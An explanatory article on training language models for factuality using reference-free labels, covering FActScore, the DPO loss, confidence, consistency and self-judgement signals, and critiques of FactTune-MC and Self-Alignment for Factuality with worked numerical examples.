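# Using a Model's Own Confidence and Consistency to Label Responses for Factuality Training

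## What is a factuality label that needs no reference?

A large language model produces text by assigning probabilities to the possible next tokens (words or pieces of words), picking one, and repeating. The result is usually fluent whether or not it is true. Researchers call the false parts hallucinations. One way to reduce them is to train the model further on comparisons. A developer samples two responses to the same prompt, marks the more truthful one, and adjusts the model so that responses like it become more probable. That mark is a factuality label, and the developer can assign it by checking both responses against a trustworthy text such as an encyclopedia. A reference-free label is derived from the model's own outputs or probabilities, without consulting an outside text.

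Researchers want such labels largely because human fact-checking is slow and expensive. For *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) hired freelance fact-checkers to check short biographies written by three commercial systems, and paid about $4 per biography. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, cite that work for figures of about nine minutes per biography and about $2,000 for 505 biographies, or roughly 76 hours of labour. Their own training set was larger, with ten biographies each of 296 people. At the same rates, checking those by hand would take about 440 hours and cost close to $12,000.

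Software can instead search a collection such as Wikipedia for relevant passages and compare the response with them, which gives a retrieval-verified label. This is far cheaper than paying people, but it works only where a good collection exists and the search finds the right passage. Reference-free labels need neither human checkers nor a collection, but they require trusting the model's own confidence or consistency as a sign of accuracy.

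### Atomic claims and factual precision

A 150-word biography is rarely entirely true or entirely false. The responses that Min and colleagues studied contained between 26 and 41 pieces of information on average, depending on the system, and 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. So they split each response into short statements that each contain one piece of information. They call these statements "atomic facts", but "atomic claims" is the better term because many of them are false.

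Tian and colleagues give the example of a generated biography that opens by calling Yo-Yo Ma a renowned flutist, born in 1951 in Paris. This opening makes at least three atomic claims, about his instrument, birth year and birthplace. Only the birthplace is right, since he plays the cello and was born in 1955. The factual precision of a response is the share of its claims that are correct, here one in three.

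FActScore estimates factual precision with the help of a knowledge source, usually Wikipedia. For a response *y*:

$$f(y) = \frac{\text{number of atomic claims in } y \text{ that the source supports}}{\text{number of atomic claims in } y}$$

A model's FActScore is the average of *f*(*y*) over the prompts it answers, excluding refusals. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, describes the same two steps of extracting the claims and then validating each one. In the automated form, a language model does both steps, using retrieved passages to validate the claims. Human evaluation gave scores of 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI, which used a search engine. For each system, the best automated variant came within two percentage points of the human score, although no single variant was best for all three. These are early systems, so their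 scores are now useful mainly as an indication of how much factuality needed to improve.

According to Min and colleagues, the measure assumes that there is no debate about whether the source supports a claim, that every claim counts equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. "Supported by Wikipedia" is also not quite the same as "true". When they searched the whole web for 30 unsupported claims about little-known people, they found support for 3.

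Precision also doesn't measure how much a response covers. A biography with two safe, correct claims scores 100%, while one with 40 claims, 36 of them correct, scores 90%. Training a model for precision alone may therefore make it write less.

### From two responses to a trained model

To make a label, a developer gives each of two responses a truthfulness score, a number that estimates how true its claims are. The score can come from FActScore or from a measure of the model's own confidence. The developer marks the higher-scoring response as preferred, and the two responses with that mark form a preference pair.

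The older way to learn from such pairs has two stages. The developer first trains a separate reward model to predict which response wins, and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do without the reward model. Their method, DPO, adjusts the language model directly so as to minimise this loss, averaged over all pairs:

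$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the preferred response (the winner) and *y<sub>l</sub>* is the other (the loser). π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*, and π<sub>0</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the starting model, a frozen copy from before preference training. (Papers usually call this copy the "reference model", but it is unrelated to reference texts.) The number β controls how close the model stays to the starting model during training, and σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

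The formula comes from the goal of earning a high reward *r* without drifting far from the starting model. The best possible model for this goal multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(*r*/β), then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives β times the log of the factor by which the response's probability has grown, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is impractical to compute because it sums over every possible response. But under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard account of paired comparisons, the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards, so the term cancels when both responses answer the same prompt. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the loss still penalizes drift implicitly because it includes the starting model.

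At the start of training, both ratios are 1, so their logs are 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.693. Suppose β is 0.1 and training doubles the winner's probability and halves the loser's. The quantity in brackets becomes 0.1 × (0.693 + 0.693) = 0.139, σ(0.139) is 0.535, and the loss falls to 0.626. Each update raises the winner's probability and lowers the loser's, with more weight on pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order.

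Plain DPO uses the truthfulness score only to decide which response in a pair is preferred, so scores of 0.81 and 0.80 produce the same kind of pair as scores of 0.95 and 0.20. If the scoring method gives the less truthful response the higher score, DPO still trains the model towards that response, because the formula contains no measure of truth.

### Why the model's confidence might stand in for truth

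Every reference-free label assumes that a model is more often right where it is more confident. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) gives a decent reason to expect this, using the example of a model completing "Lionel Messi is a". The training text mentions Messi often, so "footballer" gets a high probability and "carpenter" almost none. For "John Smith is a", the probabilities are flat, and a word drawn from a flat distribution is likely to be wrong. On this account, thin coverage in the training text causes both low confidence and error. The results of Min and colleagues fit the link between thin coverage and error, since ChatGPT's factual precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people in question became rarer.

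Calibration is one of the two main measures of how well confidence tracks truth. It is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. If a model gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 40 are correct, it is overconfident by ten percentage points on that group. If it gives another 50 with 60% confidence and 30 are correct, its confidence in that group is exactly right. Its average calibration error across the two groups is therefore five points. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) computes the error this way with ten equal groups.

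AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs (the exception is 0.6 and 0.7), so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score changes the confidences but not their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

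A preference label is more like AUROC, because it only requires the scores to be in the right order. Suppose 80% of the claims in response A are true and 60% of those in response B. An overconfident model might score them 0.98 and 0.93 and still produce the correct label, because it ranks A higher. Another model might score them 0.70 and 0.72, which is closer to the true percentages but produces the wrong label.

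This is good news for the method, with two qualifications. First, overconfidence doesn't change the ranking if it inflates both responses' scores equally, but it may be uneven. If a model is overconfident about dates in particular, a response full of dates will score too high against one without them. Second, researchers often calculate AUROC over answers to many different questions, whereas a preference pair compares two responses to the same prompt. A score that gave 0.9 to every claim about Mozart and 0.4 to every claim about an obscure composer would probably do well on a mixed set of questions, since claims about Mozart are more often right. But it couldn't be used to choose between two biographies of Mozart, because they would always tie.

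### Where the three signals come from

Researchers developed the methods behind these labels in 2022 and early 2023, mostly to detect errors after the fact. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model answer a question, then showed it the question and its answer with two options, "True" and "False". The probability the model gives to "True" is called P(True). With their largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be correct than the model's answers overall. But P(True) was sensitive to the prompt's format, and without worked examples in the prompt it was poorly calibrated and tended to be near 50%.

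Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, addressed a different problem. A model assigns probabilities to strings of words, and many strings can have the same meaning. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The model looks unsure if each string is counted as a separate answer. Kuhn and colleagues used a small classifier to test whether two answers imply each other, grouped those that do, and added up their probabilities, which gives Paris 0.9. Entropy, a measure of how spread out probabilities are, falls from 0.94 to 0.33.

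They also tested the assumption that a model's answers vary more in meaning when it is wrong. They sampled ten answers per question from a model with 30 billion parameters, using trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. The ten answers had 1.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.79, and using the entropy over meanings raised this to 0.83. Both measures did well above chance on these short answers, but there were many exceptions.

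Manakul and colleagues extended the idea to longer text and to systems whose probabilities are not available. They had GPT-3 write 238 passages in the style of Wikipedia, then sampled 20 more passages on each subject and checked every sentence of the original against them. What the model has learned well should recur across samples, while inventions should vary and contradict one another. Human annotators judged 73% of the 1,908 original sentences at least partly inaccurate.

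Tian and colleagues then moved the idea from detection to training, using a confidence score to build preference pairs for DPO. Later work has used all three signals. Confidence in a claim is the probability the model assigns to one answer to a short question about that claim, usually estimated by asking the question many times. Self-judgement is the probability the model assigns to "True" when asked whether the claim is true. Agreement between responses, a form of self-consistency, is how much of one full response's content recurs in other full responses to the same prompt.

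"Reference-free" describes only the source of the verdict, so other models can still help produce the label. Tian and colleagues, for instance, used GPT-3.5 to split responses into claims and turn the claims into questions. Llama-1-7B, a relative of the starting model, supplied the confidence scores.

All three signals miss confident errors, which are false answers that the model gives with high probability and repeats across samples. In *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a survey of detection methods, Alansari and Luqman (2025) list this as a weakness of methods based on uncertainty, and they find that consistency checks are weak at detecting subtle factual errors. They also say that retrieval is only as good as the outside source.

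### Knowing and saying

A model can make a false claim because it lacks the fact. It can also make one in a particular response despite having the fact, meaning that it often states the fact when sampled again or recognises it when shown it. In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) describe this second case as a gap between "knowing" and "telling", and they aim only to close that gap.

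A reference-free label cannot bring in a fact from outside the model. Suppose a developer asks a model 20 times where someone was born. If 14 answers name the right city and the other 6 name various wrong ones, the model knows the answer well enough that a label based on agreement will tend to favour responses with the right city. Training can then make the model name that city more reliably. If the 20 answers instead name 15 different cities, there is no consistent answer for training to reinforce. Because the model's confidence is low, a response that omits the birthplace will still score higher than one that guesses, so the model can learn to leave the birthplace out. If 16 of the 20 answers name the same wrong city, the label will favour responses with that wrong city.

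The three signals can give different estimates of a model's knowledge. Zhang and colleagues argue that confidence measured by repeated sampling still depends on the model's ability to generate the right answer, which is what fails when the model has knowledge it doesn't express. A model that rarely generates the right city might still reject the wrong one when asked directly whether it is correct, in which case self-judgement would detect knowledge that sampling misses.

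## How is confidence in single claims turned into a label?

In FactTune-MC (MC stands for model confidence), Tian and colleagues turn each claim in a response into a short question, have a model answer it many times, and treat agreement among the answers as a sign that the claim is true. They released the procedure in November 2023 and published a revised version in 2024 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with larger test sets and a second way of computing the confidence score.

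### Why the score works claim by claim

A developer could prefer whichever response the language model assigns a higher probability, but that probability depends heavily on length. It is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens, so if every token has a probability of 0.8, a response of 100 tokens is about 70,000 times less probable than one of 50. Averaging per token corrects for length but not for style. For example, an unusual phrase makes a sentence less probable but doesn't affect whether it is true. Tian and colleagues say style also has a large effect on the probability.

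A single confidence score for a whole response would also hide differences between its claims. *Fact-Level Confidence Calibration and Self-Correction* (2024) reports that confidence varies widely between claims in the same response, and that whole-response scores are distributed much like the scores of each response's most confident claim. A response with one famous fact and several guesses could therefore look reliable throughout.

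Averaging separate scores has a simple justification. If claim *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of being true, the expected factual precision of a response *y* with *N* claims is

$$E[f(y)] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

A response's expected precision is the average of its claims' probabilities of being true, even if errors come in clusters, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Three claims with probabilities of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1 have an expected precision of 0.7, and so do three claims at 0.7 each. If a model's confidence in each claim matched the claim's probability of being true, its average confidence would estimate the same quantity that FActScore estimates with Wikipedia.

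### From prompts to preference pairs

The developer starts with only prompts, such as a request for a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft, and samples ten responses to each. The sampling temperature, which controls randomness, is 1.0, so the model picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. GPT-3.5 then lists the atomic claims in every response.

Next, GPT-3.5 rewrites each claim as a question. Its prompt includes a few examples, such as turning "Hillary Clinton was born in 1947" into "In what year was Hillary Clinton born?" The question should specify the kind of answer expected. For the claim that Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello, "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" is better than "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", which could also be answered with a sport. Given the vaguer question, a model might split its answers between "cello" and "basketball" and appear unsure, even if it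 would consistently answer "cello" to the more specific one.

Llama-1-7B, a model from Meta with seven billion parameters, answers each question 20 times. A few examples in its prompt encourage short, well-formed answers. A program then groups equal answers, counting two as equal if they contain the same words once it has removed stop words (very common words such as "the" and "in"). The share of answers in the largest group is the score for the claim, and the truthfulness score of the response is the average over its claims:

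$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\text{size of the largest group of answers to question } i}{20}$$

The developer compares every pair of responses to the same prompt, marks the one with the higher average as preferred, and discards ties. The developer then trains the model with ordinary fine-tuning on all the sampled responses, followed by DPO on the preference pairs.

Ten responses can form 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs. The 2023 version trains on 296 people, which gives 296 × 45 = 13,320 pairs before accounting for ties. The ICLR version trains on 288 people and keeps another 50 for validation, so it has 12,960 training pairs by the same count. For medical questions, both versions use 150 conditions with six questions each, or 900 prompts. Each prompt has six answers, which form 15 pairs, for a total of 13,500. Tian and colleagues chose the number of answers to keep the two datasets similar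 in size.

These totals overstate the amount of separate evidence. The 13,320 biography pairs come from only 2,960 biographies. Each biography appears in nine pairs, so one badly scored biography can produce as many as nine wrong labels.

### A worked example

Take two short responses about Yo-Yo Ma, each with three claims. The answer counts below are invented, and all six claims are true.

| Response | Claim | Largest group of 20 answers | Score |
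|---|---|---|---|
| A | He was born in Paris | 18 "Paris" | 0.90 |
| A | He plays the cello | 20 "cello" | 1.00 |
| A | He graduated from Harvard | 13 "Harvard" | 0.65 |
| B | He plays the cello | 20 "cello" | 1.00 |
| B | He moved to New York at the age of seven | 9 "seven" | 0.45 |
| B | His sister is called Yeou-Cheng | 7 "Yeou-Cheng" | 0.35 |

Response A averages (0.90 + 1.00 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.85 and response B averages (1.00 + 0.45 + 0.35) / 3 = 0.60, so the developer marks A as preferred.

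A perfect fact-checker would give both responses 100% and discard the pair as a tie. The confidence score separates them because the model has less confidence in claims about Ma's childhood than in claims about his career. Training on many such pairs teaches the model to leave out claims in which it has low confidence. This is useful if claims like those in B are often wrong, but it also removes some true details.

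### Confidence in an answer and confidence in the claim

Suppose response A had said that Ma was born in Vienna. GPT-3.5 would turn this claim into the same question, "In what city was Yo-Yo Ma born?", because the question has to leave out the answer. Llama-1-7B would again answer "Paris" 18 times and, say, "Vienna" twice. The largest group would still have 18 of the 20 answers, so "born in Vienna" would score 0.90. Response A would keep its average of 0.85 and still score higher than response B, even though only A contains a false claim.

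The score measures the model's confidence in its most common answer to the question, without checking whether that answer matches the claim in the response. If two biographies differ only in giving the birthplace as Paris or Vienna, and both are scored from the same sampled answers, their scores tie and the pair is discarded. If the developer samples new answers for each biography, any difference in their scores is due to chance. When each answer has a 90% probability of being "Paris", two sets of 20 answers contain different numbers of "Paris" about 79% of the time, and the Vienna biography gets the higher birthplace score in half of those cases.

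This is partly by design. In the ICLR version, Tian and colleagues describe a response as a collection of queries to the model's knowledge, and they want responses with queries "likely to lead to correct claims", so a good label favours subjects on which the model is reliable. But this makes training less likely to close the gap between what a model knows and what it writes. A model that almost always answers "Paris" when asked but occasionally writes "Vienna" in a biography has that gap, and this score does not systematically favour the biography with the right city in DPO training.

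The mismatch matters because the training responses are sampled randomly, so the model does not always write its most common answer. If it writes biographies with the same probabilities as it answers questions, about one biography in ten will name a city other than Paris. Tian and colleagues explicitly assume that the model always writes its most common answer when they use the largest-group score, which they call max confidence.

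Their second score, expected confidence, allows for this. Let *p*(*a*) be the share of sampled answers that give answer *a*. The model writes *a* with probability *p*(*a*), and if it is perfectly calibrated, *a* is then correct with the same probability. The chance that a randomly written answer is correct is therefore

$$\text{expected confidence} = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

In Tian and colleagues' example, a model assigns 0.7 to 1955 and 0.3 to 1953 as Ma's birth year, so expected confidence is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58 and max confidence is 0.7. Expected confidence also depends on how the remaining answers are spread. If 10 of 20 answers agree and the other 10 agree on something else, both scores are 0.5. If the other 10 all differ, max confidence stays at 0.5 and expected confidence falls to 0.275.

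The formula for expected confidence averages over everything the model might have written and doesn't use the original response, so it also gives the Paris and Vienna claims the same score. At one point, however, the paper describes expected confidence as the confidence of the fact from the original response.

### Scores tied to the written claim

The simplest repair is to count the sampled answers that match the claim in the response. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, define agreement this way. For a claim *c* and *K* further answers, the score is

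$$s(c) = \frac{\text{number of the } K \text{ answers that match } c}{K}$$

Applied to the 20 birthplace answers, the three scores compare as follows.

| Score | "Born in Paris" | "Born in Vienna" |
|---|---|---|
| Max confidence | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected confidence | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Share of answers that match the claim | 0.90 | 0.10 |

With the last score, the average for the Vienna version of response A falls to (0.10 + 1.00 + 0.65) / 3 = 0.58. Response B stays at 0.60 and now has the higher score, so the label changes.

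Meyer and colleagues tested whether the measure could detect errors, but did not train on it. They put 100 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, dropped one with a disputed answer, and compared each original answer with three more. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.77 for DeepSeek and 0.79 for Sonnet, well above chance. These results are a rough guide to what 20 answers might achieve, because each model made fewer than ten errors and many questions tied. Ties are common because agreement with three extra answers can take only four values (0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1).

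Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sample three answers to a question, add the original claim as a fourth item, group the four by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups. If all three answers are "Paris", a claim of Paris gives an entropy of 0 and a claim of Vienna gives 0.56, so the false claim correctly looks less certain. But the claim is only one of the four items. If the model instead answers "Paris" once and "Vienna" twice, a claim of Paris makes two groups of two, with an entropy of 0.69. That claim has some support, yet it looks less certain than the Vienna claim in the first example, which all three answers contradict.

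A developer can also show the model the claim itself, rather than a question about it, and ask whether the claim is true. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) uses the probability the model assigns to "True" for each claim, although it still relies on GPT-4 to split the text into claims. This is self-judgement, which has different reliability problems from repeated sampling.

Tian and colleagues did not train a model on a score tied to the written claim, so their results can't show how many wrong labels come from the mismatch or how much a better-targeted score would help.

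### How questions and matching go wrong

The score depends on how the question is worded, and some of the example questions that Tian and colleagues give to GPT-3.5 don't suit this method. Their medical prompt turns a claim about the signs of breast cancer into a question about whether a lump near the breast is one of them, which invites a "yes" or "no" answer. If a response falsely listed blurred vision as a symptom and the model answered "no" 19 times out of 20, the claim would score 0.95, because the score is the largest group's share of the answers. The claim would get this high score even though the model almost always rejected it. Counting only the "yes" answers would fix this.

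Another example asks who goes through menopause. Nearly any model will answer correctly, so a response can raise its average by stating something obvious. Vague praise can lower the average. The biography prompt turns "He is one of the best in the NBA" into a question about where LeBron James ranks among NBA players. The answer can be worded in many ways, so the claim is likely to get a low score.

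A question can also miss the false part of a claim. Tian and colleagues print a biography, written by a model before preference training, that says Greta Gerwig directed *Lady Bird* in 2018. The film came out in 2017. If GPT-3.5 asked which film Gerwig directed in 2018, the model might well answer "*Lady Bird*" every time, and the wrong year would go unchecked. Asking when she directed the film would test the year.

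Farquhar and colleagues tried to reduce such problems by generating six questions per claim and averaging the results. They also told GPT-4 to avoid yes/no questions. Even so, they say the main source of errors in their procedure was the difficulty of writing well-targeted questions, and some of their questions missed obvious aspects of the claim.

GPT-4 often replied that information was unavailable, so Farquhar and colleagues treated uncertainty as maximal when more than half of the answers to a question contained phrases such as "unknown" or "not provided". The largest-group formula has no such rule, so twenty identical replies of "unknown" would get a score of 1. This may have affected FactTune-MC very little, because Farquhar and colleagues did not often see refusals from the older open models they tested, including Llama 2. A developer using a more cautious model would have to handle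 refusals.

Grouping the answers also requires care. Suppose the 20 birthplace answers are 12 of "Paris", 6 of "Paris, France" and 2 of "Vienna". A reader would group the first 18 together, which gives a score of 0.90. A program that compares words would separate "Paris" from "Paris, France", and the score would drop to 0.60. Meyer and colleagues had the same problem when they checked answers against a list of accepted ones. Their program marked "Hazell" wrong because the list had "James Hazell". Checking the apparent errors by hand raised measured accuracy by four percentage points for DeepSeek and three for Sonnet.

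Comparing answers by meaning can still overstate a model's uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers were "1 October 1998" and others just "1998". Their method put these into separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the answers agree for most purposes.

### Which design choices mattered

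In the 2023 version, Tian and colleagues built labels in six ways, trained Llama-1-7B on each set, and measured the factual precision of each resulting model. All six runs used 12 answers per claim.

| What they scored | How they matched answers | Measure | Biographies | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Words | Entropy | 69.3% | 66.0% |
| Named entities | Words | Largest group | 69.3% | 67.3% |
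| Atomic questions | Words | Entropy | 81.0% | 71.1% |
| Atomic questions | Words | Largest group | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Atomic questions | GPT-3.5 | Entropy | 77.8% | 66.1% |
| Atomic questions | GPT-3.5 | Largest group | 79.4% | 66.8% |

The named-entity method takes less computation than asking questions. Software finds names and similar expressions in a response (noun phrases, for the medical answers), and the model regenerates each one in place. Asking questions did better on biographies, by 11.7 points with entropy and 14.7 with the largest group. On medical questions, the gain was 5.1 points with entropy and zero with the largest group. Asking questions probably did better partly because the named-entity method misses some checkable claims, such as "He plays the cello", where "cello" isn't a named entity. The preceding text, including any mistakes, may also influence what the model writes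 when it regenerates a phrase in place.

The choice between entropy and the largest group made less difference. With word matching, the largest group was 3.0 points better on biographies and 3.8 points worse on medical questions. The ICLR version instead compares max confidence with expected confidence, also with mixed results. On biographies, max confidence scored higher for Llama-1 (81.9% to 79.0%), and expected confidence scored higher for Llama-2 (79.7% to 78.3%).

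GPT-3.5 matching did worse in all four comparisons, by between 0.5 and 5.0 points, even though it can recognise that "Paris" and "Paris, France" are the same answer. With the largest-group measure, biographies from the GPT-3.5 run had more correct claims on average (13.7 against 12.2) but also more incorrect ones (4.16 against 2.56).

Tian and colleagues suspect that the cause is noise. They say word matching always underestimates the entropy, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions. An equal error in both responses doesn't change their order, but errors that vary from claim to claim can, even if they are smaller on average.

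The general argument is sound, but the stated direction of the error is puzzling. Splitting equal answers into separate groups raises entropy, from 0.33 to 0.90 in the example with 12, 6 and 2 answers. Word matching could lower entropy only by merging different answers. This might happen if the program removed "before" and "after" as stop words, so that "before the war" matched "after the war". The error also probably varies with the type of answer, because a birth year has fewer common variants than the name of a university. Tian and colleagues did not test their explanation, and they did not try GPT-4 matching because of its cost.

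The table may overstate the effect of switching to GPT-3.5 matching, which lowered the biography score by 4.6 points with the largest-group measure. In the main results of the 2023 version, atomic questions with the same measure and 20 answers per claim scored 78.3% on biographies, 5.7 points below the 84.0% in the table. More answers should give a better estimate of confidence, so chance differences between runs probably account for much of this larger gap. The test set also had only 59 people, the table gives no error ranges, and the ICLR version no longer includes the matching comparison.

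The advantage of atomic questions over named entities is better supported, since it appears again in the ICLR version. On biographies, max confidence scored 81.9% with atomic questions and 74.2% with named entities. On medical questions, the scores were 66.8% and 60.5%, respectively.

### What comes from other models

FactTune-MC uses no reference text, but it depends on GPT-3.5 for its claims and questions. GPT-3.5 is not used to judge whether a claim is true, but its choice of question can change the score, as the yes/no examples show. The named-entity method needs no outside language model, but has lower precision as a result.

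In all of their experiments, Tian and colleagues computed confidence scores from answers sampled from Llama-1-7B, even when they trained Llama-2-7B and its chat version. They describe the training responses as samples from Llama-1-7B too. So only the Llama-1 experiments use a model's own confidence in the strict sense, while the Llama-2 experiments use the confidence of an older model. If Llama-2 can reliably name Ma's sister and Llama-1 can't, training on these labels will tend to make Llama-2 less likely to mention her. The labels still raised Llama-2's precision on biographies from 68.7% to 78.3%, although retrieval-verified labels raised it to 88.0%.

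### One label for many claims

Although claims are scored separately, the preference label applies to the whole response. DPO therefore favours everything in the preferred response, including any false claims, and disfavours everything in the rejected one, including the true claims. Over thousands of pairs, the effects on claims that appear equally often in preferred and rejected responses should roughly cancel out, but no single pair shows which claim determined the label.

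In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue that this coarseness limits what models learn. When they trained Llama models on pairs of biographies, factuality on other kinds of questions improved only slightly or got worse. Training changed a model's choice of tokens less than a third as often on unfamiliar tasks as on biographies. They concluded that the model had learned too little about individual facts for the training to carry over to other tasks.

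Their remedy adds preference pairs about single claims. They show the model a claim, ask whether it is true or false, and sample the verdict several times. If the model is sometimes right and sometimes wrong, they pair a correct verdict with an incorrect one. When they trained on 2,063 of these pairs per model alongside the biography pairs, performance rose by an average of 3.45% across familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

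Yuan and colleagues labelled their biographies with FActScore, so this is evidence about the size of the unit but only weak evidence about reference-free labels. The claim-level pairs also require knowing which verdict is correct. Without a reference text, a developer would have to rely on the model's majority verdict or the probability it gives to "True".

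## Can the model judge its own claims?

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang and colleagues label responses for DPO with P(True), the probability a model gives to "True" when asked whether a claim is true. They used the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2, so their results show what small models from 2023 could do.

### From verdicts to preference pairs

As in FactTune-MC, GPT-3.5 splits the sampled responses into claims and writes a question for each one. The model then sees the question with the claim as a "proposed answer". The prompt tells it to rely on its internal knowledge and offers two options, A for true and B for false. A few worked examples come first, so that the model replies with one of the two letters. The probability of "A" is the claim's P(True), and the truthfulness score of a response *y* with *N* claims is the average:

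$$s(y) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P(\text{True} \mid q_i, c_i)$$

Here *q<sub>i</sub>* is the question and *c<sub>i</sub>* is the claim. Because the claim is in the prompt, "born in Paris" and "born in Vienna" can get different scores, which is not possible with FactTune-MC.

The following example uses invented scores for four short responses about Yo-Yo Ma.

| Response | P(True) of each claim | Average |
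|---|---|---|
| A | Born in Paris 0.92, plays the cello 0.98, graduated from Harvard 0.80 | 0.90 |
| B | Born in Vienna 0.15, plays the cello 0.98, graduated from Harvard 0.80 | 0.64 |
| C | Plays the cello 0.98, moved to New York at seven 0.60, sister called Yeou-Cheng 0.55 | 0.71 |
| D | Plays the flute 0.05, born in Paris 0.92, born in 1951 0.35 | 0.44 |

Zhang and colleagues rank the responses by score, mark a top share α as preferred, and pair each of these with each remaining response. With α at 50%, A and C are preferred, and the pairs are A over B, A over D, C over B and C over D. A and C never meet, which is fortunate here because both are entirely true. For *M* responses, the number of pairs is

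$$\alpha M \times (1-\alpha)M - K$$

where *K* is the number of pairs with equal scores. Zhang and colleagues sampled 30 responses per prompt. They preferred the top 30% for Llama-1, which gives 9 × 21 = 189 pairs before ties, and the top 50% for Llama-2, which gives 15 × 15 = 225. Comparing every response with every other would give 435. Their biography training set had only 50 people, so even 225 pairs per person amount to 11,250 pairs from 1,500 biographies.

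They also checked GPT-3.5's work by hand on ten biographies. All 208 questions were sound, but 8 of the claims were ambiguous, such as one that a footballer "started his professional career", with no date or club. Farquhar and colleagues had much more trouble with their questions. Vague questions probably do less harm in self-judgement, because the model can also see the proposed answer.

### Is judging easier than generating?

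Self-judgement depends on a model being able to recognise its own false claims. One argument that it can is that judging a claim is easier than writing an answer, because a judgement is a choice between two options, while an answer is a sequence of tokens, any of which can be wrong. People likewise find it easier to recognise a name on a list than to recall it.

There is good reason to doubt that this carries over to facts. Some answers are easier to check than to find because checking takes a different, shorter calculation, such as multiplying two numbers to test a proposed factorisation. A model asked whether Ma was born in Vienna has no such calculation and has to rely on what it learned in training, as it did when it wrote the claim.

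The early evidence mixes these two situations. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes/no questions that the models tended to answer immediately and then justify. When an answer was wrong, the researchers took the false claim from the justification and asked the same model about it in a new session. On average across three tasks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 identified 87%, but the results differed greatly between tasks.

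| Task | Type of check | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this number prime? | Arithmetic | 36.9% | 92.5% |
| Do these flights connect two cities? | Reading a list in the prompt | 96.6% | 94.3% |
| Did a senator from this state attend this college? | Recalling a fact | 68.6% | 74.3% |

Only the senator task resembles fact-checking a biography, and GPT-4 did worst on it. (ChatGPT's figure may be slightly too high, since the printed count of 98 out of 153 is 64.1%.) The rates also cover only false claims, so a model that answered "no" to everything would score 100%, even though a useful judge must also accept true claims.

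The experiment does support judging claims separately from the response that contained them. In the new session, the model had no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Zhang, Press and colleagues expect the same snowballing in open-ended writing, where one mistake leads to others. Self-Alignment for Factuality avoids this because its prompt contains only a single claim and the question it answers.

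Zhang and colleagues' second piece of evidence comes from multiple-choice tests. They had Llama-2-7B choose an answer by its letter, then scored each option with P(True) and took the highest. P(True) did better on CommonSenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge (65.0% against 54.3%), and on the elementary science questions of OpenBookQA (65.4% against 55.0%). It did slightly worse on MedQA, which uses medical licensing questions (29.7% against 30.7%), and on MMLU, which covers 57 subjects (43.3% against 44.8%). Choosing a letter is also a form of recognition, since the right answer is among the options, so the results are more useful for comparing two ways of asking than for comparing judging with generating.

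### Evidence from newer models

In a more direct test, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as a made-up cure for a made-up disease, and trained eight open models on ten paraphrases of each. As training went on, they asked the models to produce each fact and to tell the right version from a wrong one. The models learned to judge the facts before they could produce them, and with more training they could usually do both.

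The researchers then continued training on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined more slowly and levelled off higher. This suggests one way a model could come to hold knowledge it rarely expresses.

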